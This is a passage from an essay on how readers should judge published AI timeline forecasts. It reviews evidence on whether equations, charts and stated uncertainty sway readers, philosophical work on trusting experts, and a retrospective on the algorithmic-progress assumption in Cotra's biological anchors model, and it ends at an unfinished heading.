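People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100, so general experience of research didn't make people less impressed. Training in a quantitative field may have, but Eriksson said that he hadn't tested this and that something else about the groups could explain the difference. He pointed to a similar result from a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, in which non-experts found psychological explanations more satisfactory when they contained irrelevant neuroscience, but neuroscientists did not.

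The study is a single experiment, and its equation was meaningless. A forecaster's equations usually mean something, and a reader who rates a report more highly because it contains a relevant calculation isn't making the same mistake. But the pattern across fields matters for AI forecasts because their readers include officials and philanthropists who can't assess the mathematics and may give it credit anyway.

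Aner Tal and Brian Wansink tested something closer to a forecaster's chart in *Blinded with Science* (online 2014, print 2016). As GBH's *Just seeing charts and graphs makes drug claims more credible* (2014) reported, 61 people read about a fictional drug that made catching a cold 40 percentage points less likely, and about half also saw a graph that repeated the numbers. Of those who saw the graph, 97% said they believed the drug worked, compared with about 68% of the others, as calculated from the counts. Tal and Wansink got similar results in a test with 56 students and in another that added the drug's chemical formula instead of a graph.

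In *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015), Tal explained the findings as part of a wider pattern. He cited an earlier experiment in which people found advertisements for unproven supplements such as shark cartilage more convincing if the text used terms they couldn't understand, like "angiogenesis inhibitor".

Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen suspected a more innocent explanation, that the graph helped people grasp how well the drug worked. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out by asking the students, about 30 minutes later, by what percentage the drug reduced illness. But a student could repeat "20%" without understanding it. So Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts* (2018), repeated both graph experiments with larger samples and a better test of understanding. They asked participants to imagine 20 people who would have caught a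 cold and to estimate how many still would after taking the drug.

| Participants | Belief in the drug with the chart | Error on the comprehension test, as a multiple of the error without the chart (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 123, from 32 countries | 87% believed, against 90% without | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 164, international | No clear difference | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 176, international | No clear difference | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
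| 160, all in the United States | Lower than without | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

Across the four experiments, which had 623 participants in total, the chart probably helped understanding a little and very likely made people less convinced. Dragicevic and Jansen wondered whether a bar labelled "Control" had reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial and deserved some caution. This is a guess, because only three of the sceptical participants they contacted in the chart group answered a follow-up question. If it's right, showing people where a number comes from can prompt them to question it, as defenders of published workings would hope.

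FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an online replication atlas, lists Dragicevic and Jansen's study as the only replication of Tal and Wansink's paper and records it as a failure. Dragicevic and Jansen didn't repeat the experiment with the chemical formula. Wansink's other work gives little reason for confidence either. According to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper*, several of his papers had been retracted for problems such as duplicated material or unreliable data, though his paper with Tal had not.

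The graph study is not reliable evidence that charts fool readers. The remaining evidence is Eriksson's equation, which suggests that decorative mathematics can slightly impress people who can't follow it.

### What readers do with a stated range

Reasoning transparency also requires analysts to say how uncertain they are. Many scientists and officials fear that this makes them look incompetent, while advocates of openness hope that it earns trust. Earlier research offers some support for both views. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies of how Americans reacted when the government gave a range for an environmental health risk. In a re-analysis of those studies, 25% to 49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

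*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

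The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the writers of the report by 0.28. The numerical range reduced trust in the number by only 0.17, which wasn't statistically significant, and made practically no difference to trust in the writers. A second experiment repeated the results for trust in the number, but the vague sentence didn't reduce trust in the source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a larger survey that showed covid statistics to 10,519 people during the pandemic. They found that a numerical range may slightly reduce trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in the source.

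Stating uncertainty doesn't raise trust on average. Giving a range leaves trust in the number about the same or slightly lower, while using a vague phrase lowers it a good deal more. An honest forecaster therefore loses little trust by publishing an interval, and Muehlhauser's advice to replace words with probabilities where the claim warrants it looks sensible.

Critics can use the same result, though. Van der Bles and colleagues noted that, statistically, readers should treat an estimate as less informative when they learn it is uncertain. In their second experiment, they gave some people a range twice as wide as the original, or told them the number could be "a lot higher or lower". These people didn't see the number as significantly more uncertain than people who got the original range or phrase did. The researchers suggested that, without context, participants may not have known whether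 a range was wide or narrow.

AI forecasts have very wide ranges, and most readers have nothing to compare them with. If they react as these participants did, an analyst could honestly and prominently widen an interval from 20 years to 40 and hardly change how much readers rely on the median.

Applying the experiments to AI forecasts is an extrapolation, because they tested uncertainty about the present, not the future. A statistical agency estimates the number of unemployed people from a sample and calculates the range with a standard formula, whereas a forecaster's range for transformative AI comes mostly from judgement. People generally dislike uncertainty when making decisions about the future, so they might react more strongly to a forecaster's range than to a statistician's.

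### Seventy-three teams with the same data

The critics' account also depends on the claim that an analyst could have reached very different answers by equally defensible methods, and there is much better evidence for this. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from many countries and asked each team to test whether more immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and the differences in method that the organisers could identify explained very little of the spread.

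*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, a review of research reforms, describes 70 teams that tested nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the data in the same way. The teams had no obvious reason to favour a particular answer, but the review notes that agreement between them could still be low, regardless of their expertise in methods.

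A reader who had seen only one of the 73 analyses could have downloaded the code, rerun it and confirmed every figure. That would have shown her that the team had made no mistakes, but told her nothing about the other 72 answers. A sensitivity analysis would have helped only if the team had thought to vary the right choices. Someone who reads a single AI forecast is in the same position, except that the social scientists had data on the outcome they were studying, and nobody has data on the arrival of transformative AI.

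Per Engzell, a sociologist, thought that readers might draw too bleak a conclusion. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), he pointed out that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one. The data contained at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, on subjects from pensions to housing. Immigration could plausibly affect support for unemployment benefits and healthcare differently, so some of the variation in results may come from teams testing different hypotheses. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke welcomed his points about specifying hypotheses carefully, but said they had never set out to find the best test. They had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it.

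Engzell's objection also applies to AI forecasting. Forecasters who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive may mean different things by the term, as Barnett's exchange with Yudkowsky showed. Clearer definitions would remove some of the disagreement, and published workings make it easier to find out how much. But Kokotajlo used the same spreadsheet as Cotra, and changing the parameters was enough to move the median by about 20 years.

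The study also weakens the case for relying on credentials, because its 161 participants were researchers working on a question in social science and their answers still varied widely. A professor has to make as many choices in an analysis as a generalist does. In many sciences, incentives make the problem worse. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability*, a review across disciplines, describes how researchers can benefit from trying many defensible analyses of a small dataset, because significant and surprising results are likely to be published even though they often fail to replicate. Forecasters face a milder version of the same temptation, since an early and exact date attracts more readers than a range of 50 years.

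### Auditing the choices

The critics' best-supported claim is that one set of published workings hides how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices. Their claim that the workings themselves impress people has weaker support, since it comes from a single experiment by Eriksson and the chart experiments count against it. The claim that caveats get lost when people repeat a forecast rests on anecdotes about a few well-known reports. None of these experiments used AI forecasts. Participants in the chart replications typically finished in about two minutes, while people who defer to a hundred-page report may have spent hours with it or never opened it. Nobody can say how much a spreadsheet adds to a forecast's credibility until someone shows readers the same forecast with and without it.

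Andrea Saltelli, known for his work on sensitivity analysis, proposed a remedy with colleagues in 2013. They called it sensitivity auditing. An ordinary sensitivity analysis varies the inputs within ranges that the modeller has chosen. An audit also questions the ranges, the structure of the model and the reasons for building it. The auditor asks, among other things:

- whether someone is using the mathematics to impress people or to win an argument;
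- which assumptions the modeller made without stating them;
- whether the modeller understated the uncertainty in the inputs to keep the output precise;
- whether the model answers the question that matters, or a different one that is easier to calculate.

An auditor would replace the 40.5 years given by the imaginary analyst at the start of this section with a range of 18 to 72, then ask why she had treated computation as the only obstacle. She might reply that the range is too wide to be useful. The auditor would probably say that her evidence doesn't support a narrower one, and that a decision which depends on the difference between 30 and 40 years needs better evidence than she has.

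An analyst can do much of this alone by publishing the rejected values next to the chosen ones, with the date each would have produced. Readers would then see the spread as well as the median. But they would still need a specialist to judge whether the range should be six to twelve factors of ten or three to fifteen, just as they do to choose between sets of inputs to Cotra's model.

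## The case that readers also need signs from outside the argument

A reader can study Cotra's spreadsheet with an open mind and still not know enough to judge it. Several philosophers have argued that most people are in this position with most of what they believe, so they have to consider who is making a claim as well as the reasons for it. For an AI forecast, this means that however much of the reasoning is visible, readers also need to check the author's credentials, interests and past forecasts, and whether independent experts agree.

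### Reasons that a reader can see but not judge

In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) pointed out that he believed many things without having evidence for them himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. He had failed to master first-year calculus and doubted that he could ever understand the evidence for relativity, but he still thought his belief was rational. On his account, a layperson has a good reason to believe something if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if she doesn't know what the expert's reasons are.

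Showing her those reasons may not change much. Hardwig could follow studies of how the mass media affect voters, but he wasn't competent to assess them because he didn't know the debates about research methods in social science. Readers of Cotra's report can have the same trouble. They can understand an estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and read its source, without learning whether neuroscientists would take the estimate seriously.

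Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. He thought a patient shouldn't read up on a condition and then diagnose himself. Laypeople can raise objections, but they have to let the expert judge them, even if the objections still seem good to them afterwards. He made an exception for signs that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. These signs matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

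Specialists depend on trust too. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 years of combined working time collecting the data, and many of the authors wouldn't have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. A forecast that draws on neuroscience, economics and chip manufacturing almost has to rely on the same kind of trust.

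Hardwig defined experts by their sustained and systematic inquiry into a question and didn't mention degrees, so a generalist who spends more than a year on AI timelines might qualify. However, he claimed that experts are more likely to be right only where sustained inquiry is an effective way to settle the question. Studying cardiology for a year clearly improves a person's diagnoses, but nobody knows how much the same time spent on AI timelines improves forecasts.

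Hardwig also admitted that laypeople have no good method when the best experts disagree. He thought they should suspend belief or, if they can't, accept that the basis for their belief isn't rational. A funder that has to set an AI safety budget can't suspend belief for long.

### One novice and two experts

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) thought that laypeople could do better than this. He imagined a novice who has to decide which of two apparent experts to trust on a subject where she has no opinions of her own that would help her choose.

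Goldman called a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if she may be able to check it. An expert's argument usually contains many esoteric statements, and the novice also has trouble judging how well they support the conclusion. So she can rarely get what he called direct justification, which requires her to be justified in believing both the premises and that they support the conclusion.

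A novice may still get indirect justification from how two experts argue. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other answers none in return, the novice can't tell whether the answers are correct. But she can reasonably take the pattern as a sign that the first expert knows more, and so is more likely to be right. Goldman put less weight on quick, smooth responses, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. The length and polish of a written report deserve the same caution.

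Reasoning transparency is meant to give readers direct justification. Readers of Cotra's report can get it for her arithmetic, but most of them have to rely on indirect justification for her inputs.

The published dispute about the report gives readers some help. Yudkowsky wrote a long critique, and *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, roughly half of which is quotations, defends the report. Its author was often surprised by how people had mischaracterised what others wrote, and thought that Yudkowsky had done so here. A reader who knows nothing about brains can check that complaint by comparing the critique with the report. Mischaracterisation is a reason to trust a critic's other descriptions less, though the critic may still be right about AI. Readers can make this check only when both sides have put their reasoning in writing.

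Goldman also distinguished two senses of "expert". Experts in the strong sense know many truths about a field's main questions. Experts in the weak sense know the evidence, the arguments and what prominent researchers make of them, but may be largely wrong about the answers. A good generalist is often an expert in the weak sense, which helps a reader who wants a guide to the literature more than one who wants to know when an AI milestone will arrive.

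### Goldman's five sources, applied to Cotra's report

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between experts. For Cotra's 2020 report, they look like this:

| Source of evidence | What readers of the report have | Does reasoning transparency supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against | 169 pages, a spreadsheet, critiques and replies | Mostly, for readers who can follow them |
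| Agreement from other experts | Support from several researchers, some of them colleagues | Partly, if authors say whose views they relied on |
| Credentials and other experts' ratings | No academic post in any of the main fields | No, though it asks authors to admit the lack |
| Interests and biases | An employer that would use the answer to set budgets | Partly, if authors disclose them |
| Track record | A median date 30 years away | No, but precise numbers make later scoring possible |

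Readers often count how many experts are on each side, and Goldman used probability theory to show how this count can mislead them. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an analyst, Xavier, is twice as likely to accept it if it is true as if it is false. When the reader learns that Xavier accepts it, the odds that it is true become two to one, or 67%. If Yasmin is just as reliable and reaches the same view independently, the odds become four to one, or 80%. But if Yasmin accepts whatever Xavier accepts, she would have agreed with him whether or not the claim was true, so the reader should stay at 67%.

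Yasmin doesn't have to be a perfect follower for this to happen. Even if she copies Xavier only 80% of the time, her agreement adds nothing as long as she is just as likely to copy him when he is wrong. It adds something only if:

P(Yasmin agrees, given that Xavier accepts the claim and it is true) > P(Yasmin agrees, given that Xavier accepts the claim and it is false)

Goldman gave two ways for her to meet this condition. She could reach her view by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or test Xavier's reasons against objections he hadn't considered.

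Much of the agreement with Cotra's report is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because Davidson's 2023 model and several others reused her approach or her spreadsheet. The eight colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute who drew their curves separately were more independent, at least when they drew them. Published workings help because readers can see which numbers one forecast took from another, which they can't do when two professors give similar dates in interviews.

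David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that non-independent agreement can still count as evidence, and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Such agreement could be evidence if followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If careful people compared several forecasters and chose to defer to Cotra, their choice is some evidence that she is reliable, even if they then repeated her numbers without checking them.

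Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, because they show that established experts were satisfied with someone's command of the field. But novices need some reason to trust the people who award them. He thought results could provide one, because if some experts have visibly succeeded, it is plausible that the people they trained have similar skills. He also cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but that their real expertise was very doubtful.

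Nobody has an established record of predicting decades ahead when transformative technologies will arrive, so nobody can teach that skill. A doctorate in machine learning certifies a different skill, building and studying AI systems. Cotra's lack of credentials therefore matters mainly for inputs such as her estimate of how much computation the brain does, where other people have relevant training and a record of results.

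Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Open Philanthropy's interest, unlike a drug company's, has no obvious direction. A sceptic could say that it had a reason to want early dates because it already funded work on AI risk, but Yudkowsky suspected a bias towards comfortably late ones. Disclosing Cotra's employer therefore gives readers a reason to be careful, but doesn't show them which way to adjust the forecast.

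Goldman worried more about biases that a whole field shares, because agreement within the field doesn't help expose them. He suggested that a research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to outsiders in order to win funding. Most people who study AI timelines full-time presumably went into the subject because they already thought advanced AI would matter enormously. Disclosing that belief doesn't necessarily help readers correct for its influence. University departments have shared biases too, so this problem isn't a reason to trust them instead.

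Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. Ordinary people in 2000 had no way of knowing whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there can see for themselves that day. If someone repeatedly gets such things right in advance, a novice can infer that the person has a special way of knowing them, without understanding what it is. The inference is strongest when there are many possible answers, as when engineers first worked out how to land a spacecraft on the Moon, because a lucky guess is then very unlikely.

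Cotra's median date will take decades to test, but her assumptions about chip prices, training budgets and algorithmic progress are easier to check in the meantime. A bare forecast of "fifty years" can't be scored until the fifty years are nearly over. Publishing the reasoning behind a forecast therefore helps build a track record, which is useful to later readers but not to those deciding whether to trust the report when it comes out.

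### Whether laypeople can use these signs

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed similar criteria for ordinary citizens in a 2011 paper, *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She asked them to consider experts' training and standing in the relevant field, and then their honesty, including any conflicts of interest or misleading statements. She also wanted citizens to check whether experts behave responsibly towards critics, since someone who avoids scrutiny or keeps repeating refuted claims deserves less trust. Finally, citizens should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson thought anyone with a secondary education and internet access could do this for climate change.

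Generalist forecasters tend to do badly on Anderson's test of standing, but they can do well on responsibility, as Lifland did when he helped titotal check the critique of Lifland's own model. Her last step is the hardest to apply to AI timelines, because the leading specialists don't agree with each other as climate scientists do. A citizen who follows her procedure may learn whom to listen to and still not have an answer.

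Citizens may also misread the signs. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen cites research in which juries trusted a show of confidence more than real expertise. Reasoning transparency could make this worse for an honest analyst, who writes "I haven't checked" next to a claim that a less careful rival states without a caveat.

Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that openness can produce a flood of information that only adds to people's confusion unless they can sort and assess it. Nguyen gives the example of an economist who publicly posts spreadsheets that only another economist can decipher. The public has access to the information but can't use it to decide anything. By this standard, a forecaster who publishes her code has been transparent to programmers. To be transparent to an official, she would also have to explain which inputs matter,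 who is competent to judge each of them and what those people think.

### When explaining the reasons makes the judgement worse

O'Neill's second complaint was that people who know outsiders will read everything they write may hide their real reasons and make up others. Nguyen argues that the damage can go further. When experts have to justify themselves to non-experts, they can't use many of their actual reasons, because it takes expertise to appreciate them. This pressures them to act on reasons that outsiders will accept. An expert may respond by inventing a public justification, by taking only actions she can justify publicly, or by coming to think in the public terms herself. Nguyen considers the last response the most harmful, because the expert has then stopped using her expertise.

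One of his examples is Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities. For much of its existence, it relied mainly on the share of donations that a charity spent on its own running costs. Donors could understand this measure quickly, and low costs looked good to them. But charities competed for better ratings by employing too few people to do their work properly.

Nguyen was mainly writing about outsiders who oversee experts, often with simple metrics. Reasoning transparency differs because Muehlhauser lets authors cite "general intuitions" as support. A doctor filling in a form may have to replace a hunch with an official criterion, but a forecaster can publish the hunch and call it one, and so has much less need to invent reasons.

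The pressure on the analyst's own thinking is harder to remove. Nguyen regards demands to explain one's deliberation as more intrusive than demands to show results, and reasoning transparency requires such explanations. Suppose a forecaster strongly suspects that progress will depend on a few research insights but can't explain why, and she has good data on chip prices. She will find it much easier to write a report about chip prices, and by the time she has finished, she may believe that progress depends on them instead. Nothing shows that Cotra focused on computation for this reason, but readers couldn't tell from her report if she had.

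A critic of the report made the case for unexplained judgement with an old story. A company calls a retired engineer back to fix a machine that keeps failing. He walks around it in silence for an hour and makes a chalk mark, and the younger engineers unscrew the plate there and find the fault. He bills the company $500, which he itemises on request as $5 for the chalk mark and $495 for knowing where to put it.

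In the critic's version, any bureaucracy can get a 169-page report with equations and graphs for the $5. The other $495 pays for the right conclusion, which requires mostly informal and tacit knowledge. The critic thought people normally pass on such knowledge through apprenticeships, or perhaps in a dialogue that shows where earlier thinkers went wrong, and never in a long report with graphs.

The story works because the younger engineers found the fault where he had put the mark. If he had left before anyone opened the machine, the company couldn't have told him from a confident fraud. Nguyen calls a success that non-experts can recognise, such as a bridge that stays up, a "litmus test". He warns that non-experts often choose bad tests, such as assuming that a wine expert must always be able to tell red from white by taste.

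Forecasts of transformative AI have no such test until the event gets close. Someone who claims to be good at making them therefore needs a record of earlier correct judgments, and a single success may not be enough. The only alternative to "sooner than Cotra thinks" is "later", so a guesser would be right about half the time. Correctly naming the year, or describing in advance which methods would succeed, would be much stronger evidence of skill.

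The critic also said that readers should care only about whether each step is valid and whether the conclusion turns out to be accurate. This fits the story badly, because nobody can check the steps of an argument that its author hasn't written down, and readers judge accuracy from a track record. A reader who follows this advice will want explicit predictions from everybody, including people whose skill is tacit.

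Nguyen does not want to abolish transparency, because he thinks outsiders can't easily distinguish corruption from the pursuit of goals that only experts understand. He prefers experts to answer to other experts, who are less likely to misunderstand them. He also describes a way to build trust step by step, borrowed from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. People can trust engineers because their bridges stay up. The engineers trust certain materials scientists, who trust certain physicists. Someone reading an AI forecast could start with people who make testable predictions about chips or training costs, and ask them whose broader judgement they respect. However, the chain gets weaker as it moves further from what the reader can test.

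### Reports without referees

Peer review is a common way for experts to check each other's work. The philosopher David Thorstad argues on his blog, Reflective Altruism, that effective altruists rely too much on work that hasn't been peer reviewed. He also objects that they treat some writers as authorities on subjects in which those writers have little expertise. Long reports and blog posts on AI risk are an obvious target for both complaints.

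Defenders can reply that journals are a poor fit for this work because few would print 169 pages of synthesis across several disciplines. Referees also let through bad research, as Roodman found when he reviewed the studies of incarceration.

These replies explain why the whole report might have to appear outside a journal, but not why every part of it should. An author could send the estimate of the brain's computation to a neuroscience journal and the assumptions about hardware prices to one that covers semiconductors, then cite the published papers in the longer report. This would be slow, and an input that changes quickly might be out of date before it was published. Journal review would make more sense for the brain estimate, which doesn't change every few months.

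Open Philanthropy's reports did go through expert review, which a defender could call a form of refereeing. But a journal's editor can refuse to publish a report, and usually has less stake in its conclusion than the organisation that commissioned it. An author who invites comments can read a serious objection, disagree with it and publish anyway. That may be the right decision, and readers benefit if the objection appears beside the report. But laypeople who can't judge the objection then face Goldman's problem of having to decide between the author and the reviewer.

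### Three kinds of reader

How much a reader needs outside signs depends on what he or she already knows.

A layperson, such as an official with an afternoon to spare, needs signs from outside the argument for almost everything. She can check whether a critic quoted the report fairly, whether the author answered the main objections, and how confident the author claims to be, but she can't judge the inputs that determine the date. Finding the report convincing after a close reading is weak evidence that it is right, because a well-written report with a bad estimate of the brain's computation would probably have convinced her too. She would do better to spend part of the afternoon asking specialists about two or three of the inputs.

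A fellow generalist can do a lot more. He can rerun the model, follow the citations, notice that a conclusion needs an unstated assumption, and see how far the forecast date moves when he changes a number. Visible reasoning helps him more than the author's credentials would. But he may share the author's gaps in training, and often her friends, employer and general outlook. His approval shows that the argument is coherent, but may add little evidence that her claims about the brain are true. He is also the reader most likely to overestimate himself, because he understands every sentence and can easily mistake this for knowing whether the sentences are true.

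A specialist can assess part of the report directly. A neuroscientist doesn't need to know where Cotra studied to judge her estimate of the brain's computation, and would learn more from her calculations than from her degrees. But on chip prices or company spending, the neuroscientist is a layperson, much as most of the 99 physicists were for most of their own paper. Readers therefore need to hear from several specialists. An author can make the specialists' separate judgements much easier to collect by marking which field each claim belongs to and which claims would change the forecast date most if wrong.

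## Biological anchors: a published model with one badly wrong number

In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra said that she had researched the rate of algorithmic progress less than any other input. Within five years, measurements suggested that algorithms were improving about four times as fast as she had assumed, and this input did more than any other to make her forecast date too late. The report is a good test of whether openness leads anyone to fix the input that matters, because Cotra had already told readers where to look.

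### From a brain to a date

Cotra's model estimates when developers will be able to afford the computation needed to train a transformative AI system. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. GPT-3, the leading language model when she wrote, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains how Ajeya Cotra used the brain to estimate the computation needed to train a human-level system. She assumed that such a system would need about 10¹⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second to run. If each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) accounts for about ten FLOP per second, the system has about 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. She then used trends from past machine learning projects to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model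 that large.

The answer also depends on how far ahead the system has to plan, so Cotra repeated the calculation for horizons from seconds to years and used the results for some of her six anchors. Another, the evolution anchor, adds up all the computation animal brains performed over evolutionary history. In practice it counts only nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that other animals hardly affect the total. She weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them into one probability distribution.

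The requirement then comes within reach as companies spend more on their largest training runs, each dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed. On the evolution anchor, for example, the requirement starts at about 10⁴¹ FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years. Cotra allowed for it to fall by a factor of about 100,000, to about 10³⁶.

It is often easier to multiply the three trends together and say that "effective computation" grows by a certain factor each year. If that factor stays constant, the waiting time is:

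years = factors of ten still to cross ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The full model gives a probability for every year, and Cotra's median came out at about 2050.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the method back to cruder forecasts by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who asked when computers would match the number of operations a brain performs per second. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's main improvement was to ask how much computation it would take to train such a system, which is far more than it takes to run one. She also tried to estimate how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount.

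### The input she had researched least

"I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," Cotra wrote in a note that Alexander reprints in his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She had spent less time thinking about this component than about any of the model's other three main components.

Her main source was a 2020 paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, both then at OpenAI. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, a well-known model from 2012. The 2019 classifier needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Across all six, the computation needed halved about every 16 months, so algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year.

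Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, Katja Grace's 2013 study of six domains. She did not examine it in detail because it mostly predated the deep learning boom and was hard to convert into the form she needed. She relied instead on someone who knew the results and thought they implied a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

She then lowered the rate. Image classification is a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, so researchers could work directly on improving the score, but they couldn't do that for a transformative model because nobody had trained one. She also thought that such a model might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She settled on a gain of roughly 30% a year, or a halving time of a little over two and a half years. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" here, and that she expected many readers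 to change her assumptions.

This is excellent writing by Muehlhauser's standards. Readers learn what Cotra read, what she skipped, whose summary she relied on, which way she adjusted the number and why. But she adjusted it in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that, according to later research, measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already made most of the easy improvements to it. Advancing the best AI systems is a hard task with more improvements left to find, so algorithms for them improved faster than the AlexNet study suggested.

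### Checking the inputs against later data

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's takeoff model, which builds on Cotra's, with data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing and AI. Alexander used Crox's comparison to grade Cotra and Davidson. They came fairly close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. They left out the length of training runs, which also grew. They assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year, while Epoch's figure was 200%.

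Cotra deserves credit for the spending assumption. A commenter on Alexander's post wrote that he had admired the report in 2020 but dismissed this part as a beginner's mistake. He thought she hadn't understood the difference between venture capital and the much larger debt markets that spending on this scale would require. Investors have since provided the money, and he conceded that he had been wrong.

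In Epoch's data, physical computation grew by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3.0, so effective computation grew by a factor of about 10.7. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation to grow by a factor of 3.6. That figure looks like a mistake, because it is also the observed growth in physical computation alone. Crox put annual growth in Davidson's original interactive model at a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 12 in the data. His 12 is close to Alexander's 10.7, given that estimates of physical growth vary, but his 2.5 is well below Alexander's 3.6.

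If 2.5 is right and algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3, then physical computation grew only about 1.9 times a year in Davidson's model, roughly half the observed rate. Algorithmic progress was still the largest error, but the model also underestimated growth in physical computation by more than Alexander suggests.

Alexander describes the distance to transformative AI as about twelve factors of ten, or twelve orders of magnitude. At his expected rate of 3.6, crossing it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6), or 21.6 years. At 10.7 it takes 11.7 years. The table keeps physical growth at the level implied by his 3.6 and changes only algorithmic progress:

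| Source of the algorithmic rate | Halving time | Yearly gain | Years to cross 12 factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's study, slow end | 36 months | 1.26 times | 22.1 |
| Cotra's choice | 32 months | 1.3 times | 21.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted | 16 months | 1.7 times | 18.0 |
| Grace's study, fast end | 13 months | 1.9 times | 16.7 |
| Epoch | 7.6 months | 3.0 times | 13.1 |

Correcting this one input therefore removes 8.5 of the 9.9 excess years. The conclusion is similar if we start from Crox's 2.5, where correcting algorithmic progress alone shortens the wait from 30.2 years to 15.8. Real growth rates won't stay fixed for decades, and Crox expected the cost of training runs to grow more slowly from about 2030.

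In this sum, the growth rate matters more than an anchor. Overestimating the computation needed by a factor of ten would add 1.8 years at Cotra's rate of growth, whereas an error in the growth rate changes the time needed for each of the twelve factors of ten. Readers could easily miss this because the anchors are the strange, memorable part of the report and gave it its name.

### How much one correction explains

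Alexander writes that Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model and got a prediction of AGI in 2030. But in Crox's own account, Epoch's growth rates only moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. He reached 2030 by also reducing the computation needed for full automation, from about 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³².

He made the reduction because he estimated that AI systems from late 2024 could already automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research. His central estimate was 2.5%, which he conceded was hard to ground in data. Davidson's model assumes a certain distance between automating a few tasks and automating all of them, so starting further along brings full automation closer. Crox attributed about half of the total change to the growth rates.

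So correcting one parameter set by judgement produced a date of 2030 only in combination with another such parameter. Epoch's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain, because its researchers had few data points, had to combine different evaluations and couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. Crox's conservative scenario used a gain of only 1.5 times a year, to allow for critics who think Epoch's estimate is too high.

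The event hasn't happened yet. A commenter asked Alexander how he could say that a forecast for 2043 or 2053 had failed, and he agreed that this was a judgement call. He argues that the model depends on a rate now known to be wrong, and that correcting the rate gives a much earlier date. Another commenter wondered whether progress on the hard task would also slow as researchers used up the easy improvements. Alexander wasn't sure. If progress does slow, the date will move later again.

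### Who saw the weakness in time

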